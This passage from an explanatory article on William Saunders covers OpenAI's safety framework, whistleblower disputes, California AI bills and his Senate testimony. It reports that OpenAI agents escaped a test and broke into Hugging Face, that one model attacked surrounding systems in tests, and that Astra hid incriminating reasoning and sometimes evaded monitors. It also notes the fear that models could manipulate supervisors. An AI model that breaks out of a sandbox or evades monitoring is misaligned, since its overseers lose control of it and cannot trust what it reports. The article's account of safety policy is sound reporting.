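The last demand required the most of companies because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed and then publish material the company had good reason to protect, such as details that would help someone misuse a model. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one existed.

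OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and the board's new Safety and Security Committee. Both were internal, whereas the signatories wanted a way to reach people outside the company. In *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), a Center for Humane Technology interview released three days after the letter, Saunders discussed why he had left OpenAI and signed the letter.

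People often call Saunders a whistleblower, and the word fits him in its everyday sense of an insider who warns the public about a danger in his employer's work. In the narrow legal sense, a whistleblower reports suspected lawbreaking, usually to an authority, but Saunders's main complaint was that the conduct he feared would be legal. He had also already resigned when he spoke out, and he relied on his own account rather than leaked documents. He testified to the Senate in September 2024.

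### How OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI has since faced the decision that Saunders and the executive argued about, but under changed rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the capabilities the company tracks and kept three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical must have them even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

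The meaning of a rating also changed. Under the 2023 rules, safeguards could lower a model's rating, and OpenAI could release the model once the rating fell to Medium. Under the 2025 rules, the rating describes the model's capabilities, and safeguards do not alter it. OpenAI can release a model it still rates Critical if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. This is compatible with the commitment as Saunders described it, which was about reducing risk. But a great deal now depends on who makes that judgment, and this has changed little since 2023. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

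OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Such competition is one plausible answer to the executive's question.

Before any model was rated Critical, outside groups were already disputing how OpenAI applied the rules. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had accused the company of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Midas Project's founder and the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have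 already reached the Critical level. If they were right, the requirement to halt development applied earlier than OpenAI acknowledged.

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model on 7 August, about a different system, its upcoming model Astra. The company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued at the time that such models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

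OpenAI then slowed development without stopping it entirely, and described the measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, along with many other Astra projects that did not yet meet new security requirements. Smaller-scale training continued. Automated monitors now watched Astra whenever it used tools, and staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

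OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The large training run had already restarted on 28 August.

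To support its judgment, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, initially to a small group of testers.

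OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. Six days later, the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

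OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The update therefore seems to have been unfinished when Astra came out.

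Saunders had feared that OpenAI would release a Critical model without reducing the risk. The delays and new safeguards are evidence that the company did not simply ignore the danger. But OpenAI still set the standard, decided that it had met it, and gained commercially from that decision.

### The firings of October 2026

The month after the release, a dispute broke out over how freely OpenAI's safety staff could speak to outsiders. On 8 October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over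 AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate explanation for each of them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and said he had followed company policies that OpenAI was still writing at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported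 it within minutes.

All three denied leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece co-written by people who support AI whistleblowers.

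The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can share information in good faith, for the sake of safety, and still break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened, or whether OpenAI enforced rules it had not made clear, without seeing the policies and the investigation's findings. The Right to Warn signatories had wanted employees to be able to take concerns to independent organisations while protecting trade secrets. Korbak and Balesni were in contact with such organisations as part of their jobs, and they and OpenAI disagreed about what they could share.

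Unlike Saunders in 2024, the three criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week of leaving. They asked it to explain clearly how staff may work with outside groups, and not to use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. That work has continued. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations were starting assessments inside the company, with protocols for talking to employees and publishing their findings.

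## Principles, Senate testimony and later work, 2024 to 2026

After he resigned, Saunders continued to consider whether OpenAI might ever release a Critical model. He published his answer on 30 August 2024 in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay that also explained his departure. It sets out eight principles for people developing a technology that could cause a disaster.

### The Manhattan Project and the eight principles

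While at OpenAI, Saunders sometimes dreamed about what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thought he might have joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, then watched in horror as the United States used it on Japan. He hoped he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who left the project once it was clear Germany would not have a bomb. Or he might have signed Leo Szilárd's petition, which asked President Truman to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb.

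People had plausible arguments both for joining the project and for bombing Japan, since each seemed likely to prevent something worse. Saunders therefore distrusted judging every decision by its expected consequences. The person deciding may have the facts wrong, or may have absorbed colleagues' views without noticing. He preferred rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow, including people who are mistaken about their position. Philosophers call this rule consequentialism. One reader replied that someone who judges case by case could arrive at the same rules by being humble enough about their judgment.

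Two of the principles apply to high-risk decisions, meaning those where reasonable arguments suggest that one option could lead to disaster. Developers should seek the broadest legitimate authority possible, and at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. They should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. If the benefits are 1.1 times the costs, a small error in the estimate could reverse the result. Saunders suggested that benefits of 10 times the costs might be enough.

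He also ranked the evidence a developer might offer that a system is safe, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the system cannot cause the harm.
2. A solid theory of the technology that gives a precise estimate of the risk.
3. A "safety case", an argument that dangerous behavior cannot happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous capabilities and fail.
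5. Tests that do bring them out, after which the developers understand the cause and fix every problem of that kind.
6. The same, except that the developers only patch the specific behavior they saw.
7. An argument in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or a general feeling that the system is probably fine.

Saunders thought the first two were out of reach for AI. He considered patching unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, because developers who do not understand a fault cannot know how many similar ones remain. He had seen this on a small scale in Road Runner, where the agent found another way to die for points after the Blocker stopped its usual one.

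Saunders's example of strong evidence was the calculations done before the Trinity test of July 1945, when some scientists feared that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life. He wrote that the calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, and that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. A reader corrected him, pointing out that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test, and that the scientists' later report ended by calling for further work. If Saunders's best example falls short of his own standard, AI developers will find that standard very hard to meet.

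Saunders defined a race by how people justify their actions. For example, suppose a company puts the public at risk by releasing a model before it has finished testing. If it does this because it believes beating a rival will leave the world better off, it is racing, even if the rival takes no notice. He thought anyone at a leading Western AI company who would prefer AGI to arrive more slowly should accept that their employer is in a race.

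Racers should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. An AI company could stop without closing, by working to make its existing models more reliable instead of making models more capable. Racers should also find out how close the rival is. For example, a company that cites competition with China should consult people who track the construction of Chinese data centres rather than rely on rough guesses. They should then weigh how bad the rival's victory would be against the danger of racing. Saunders feared an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he was more afraid that both sides would cut corners on safety.

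The remaining principle for races is to seriously try alternatives, such as negotiating or making it easier for foreign researchers to immigrate. Saunders also mentioned sabotage, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. He would leave that to governments and did not condone it at the time.

The last two principles are about power. People should not give power to anyone they cannot hold accountable. Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, but they had no say in its use, and Szilárd's petition never reached Truman. People should also notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles, for instance because managers keep important information from them. Saunders thought the safest default in that situation is to leave.

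### Objections to the principles

One reader argued that a tenfold margin would stop responsible developers from doing almost anything risky, though he conceded that the rule might still be a good one. If releasing a model created a 1 in 100 chance of one disaster but removed a 3 in 100 chance of another by helping defenders, the release would make the world safer. The rule would still forbid it, because the risk removed is only three times the risk added.

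Saunders conceded that he had been mixing up different kinds of decisions and no longer endorsed a tenfold margin for risks to human survival. He suggested that a developer should instead be about 95 per cent sure of doing more good than harm, after allowing for its own bias. He would still be suspicious if the expected good and harm were nearly equal. The new test would permit the release in the example if the developer were confident enough in both figures. The result therefore depends heavily on who makes the estimate, because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to be confident.

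Other readers doubted that developers should answer to as broad a public as possible. They argued that a large audience may agree only on crude principles and misread what a company tells it, and that the company may respond by speaking only through its press office. They thought a small group of trusted auditors who work in the open would do better. Saunders acknowledged that his idea was vague and perhaps too idealistic, but he still wanted to know whether a company was trying at all to answer to more people.

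He also softened his advice about leaving. He would not blame someone who saw something wrong but decided after careful thought that they had no real way to change it. Such a person might stay at an AI company while keeping in mind what would make them quit.

### California's SB 1047

Saunders applied the principles to Senate Bill 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener had introduced. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training, then assess the model's risks and submit to outside audits before using or releasing it. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Earlier versions would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office whose duties included reviewing annual reports from developers,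 according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, opposed the original text. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to know which precautions worked. It wanted to remove the division, whose powers it considered vague, and to rely mostly on deterrence. Each company would write and publish its own safety plan. If a catastrophe followed, the plan's quality would help determine whether the company was liable. Anthropic thought this should appeal even to sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

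Saunders objected that the companies would not be the only ones at risk. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that had misjudged a risk or did not believe in it, and the threat of liability does little to deter a company that expects no harm. He also regretted the loss of the division, which could have hired people who understood AI to represent the public. It would only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have issued fines. He thought Anthropic could have asked for lower fines if it was worried about misguided enforcement.

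His argument about miscalculation is good, but he overstated how much freedom Anthropic wanted companies to have. Under its proposal, the state could not decide whether a company's plan was any good, but it could still act before any harm occurred if the company failed to follow the plan, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Legislators removed the division and adopted many of Anthropic's other changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. Anthropic was still concerned about how the state would regulate auditors and considered the whistleblower protections too broad. Saunders saw some good faith in this change of position.

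He was much harsher about his former employer. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day, arguing that the federal government should regulate risks to national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the rules but hardly to what the rules required.

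Saunders responded the next day in an open letter with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and had also resigned. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its offices. They added that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. They also argued that the federal efforts OpenAI preferred did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that could foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Their criticism of the federal approach gained some support in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which OpenAI had cited as part of that approach.

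Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their cost rather than by how people used them. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, and Anthropic (2025) said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lists topics that a plan must address, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but lets the developer decide what the measures are. It does not create a Frontier Model Division or require audits. The law is closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to what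 Saunders wanted.

### Testimony to the Senate

Twelve days before the veto, Saunders testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, or by September 2027. As evidence of rapid progress, he cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. It had gone from failing to qualify for the computer science competition he had trained for in high school to winning a gold medal in it.

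This was true only under conditions he did not mention. OpenAI had given a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants may submit 50 attempts at each problem. With that limit, the model scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 attempts per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. But Saunders was right about the trend, and a year later an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level under the normal limit.

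His statement that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat matches OpenAI's findings. The company considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal.

Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. The evidence for these weaknesses is his own account, though he had worked at the company and made the claim to Congress. A 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system supports a general complaint about its security, but the intruder reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models.

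He also testified that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing and might therefore miss a dangerous capability in a later model. His letter with Kokotajlo cites as an example the early use of GPT-4 in India, which violated OpenAI's safety procedures. Microsoft, which ran that trial in its Bing search engine, at first denied this and then confirmed it. In July 2024 the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

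Finally, Saunders said that no one knew how to ensure that AGI would be safe and controlled. A sufficiently capable model might manipulate its supervisors or hide bad behavior until after its release. He said that the Superalignment team had trouble getting enough resources to work on this problem, and that its leaders and many of its main researchers then left. Leike had also written in May that the team had been short of computing power.

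Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. The day before the hearing, the company had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay releases. But its members were still OpenAI directors, and Saunders wanted outside supervision.

He asked Congress for three things, and the law has gone furthest on protecting employees. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it might not have covered an interpretability researcher like Saunders. It also does not protect people who go to the press. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect employees nationwide,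 but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year.

Saunders also wanted outside groups to test models before and after release and share the results. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The law therefore did not oblige OpenAI to accept the assessments that METR and others began inside the company in November 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing in September 2025, but their bill had not passed by the end of the year.

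Third, he asked for an independent oversight body like the one the same two senators had proposed earlier. The closest equivalent in state law is an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, created under the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. California divides the work between its emergency services office, which receives incident reports, and its attorney general.

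### METR and the Musk lawsuit

In his essay, Saunders had written that he planned to help build expertise in government or civil society instead of joining another AI company. He then went to METR, a non-profit, which listed him as a member of technical staff in April 2025 and as former staff by June 2026. His METR profile covers his earlier research but not his projects there, when he left or his next job.

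While at METR, he took part in a legal dispute over who should control OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission. On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief from twelve former employees (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They included Saunders, Kokotajlo, Sastry from the Atari project and Wu from the work on critiques.

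OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit that controlled the business would become only a shareholder. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the twelve argued that non-profit control had persuaded people worried about safety to join OpenAI, sometimes over Google or Anthropic. They also argued that the company could no longer credibly keep its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI, because shareholders would want the company to race if it had fallen behind.

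In his essay, Saunders had counted this promise as an alternative to racing but thought it mostly unrealistic. He still signed the brief, which defended the promise as a safeguard.

OpenAI responded that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. Todor Markov, another of the twelve, stressed that they were not supporting Musk personally. He told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage.

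OpenAI nevertheless changed the part of the plan that the former employees had objected to most. In May 2025 it announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the new corporation and held a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 per cent, according to Nolan's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025). Taylor credited the changes to nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees had publicly argued for the same outcome, but nothing shows that their brief influenced it.

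Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims on 18 May. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, Fortune (2026) noted. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.
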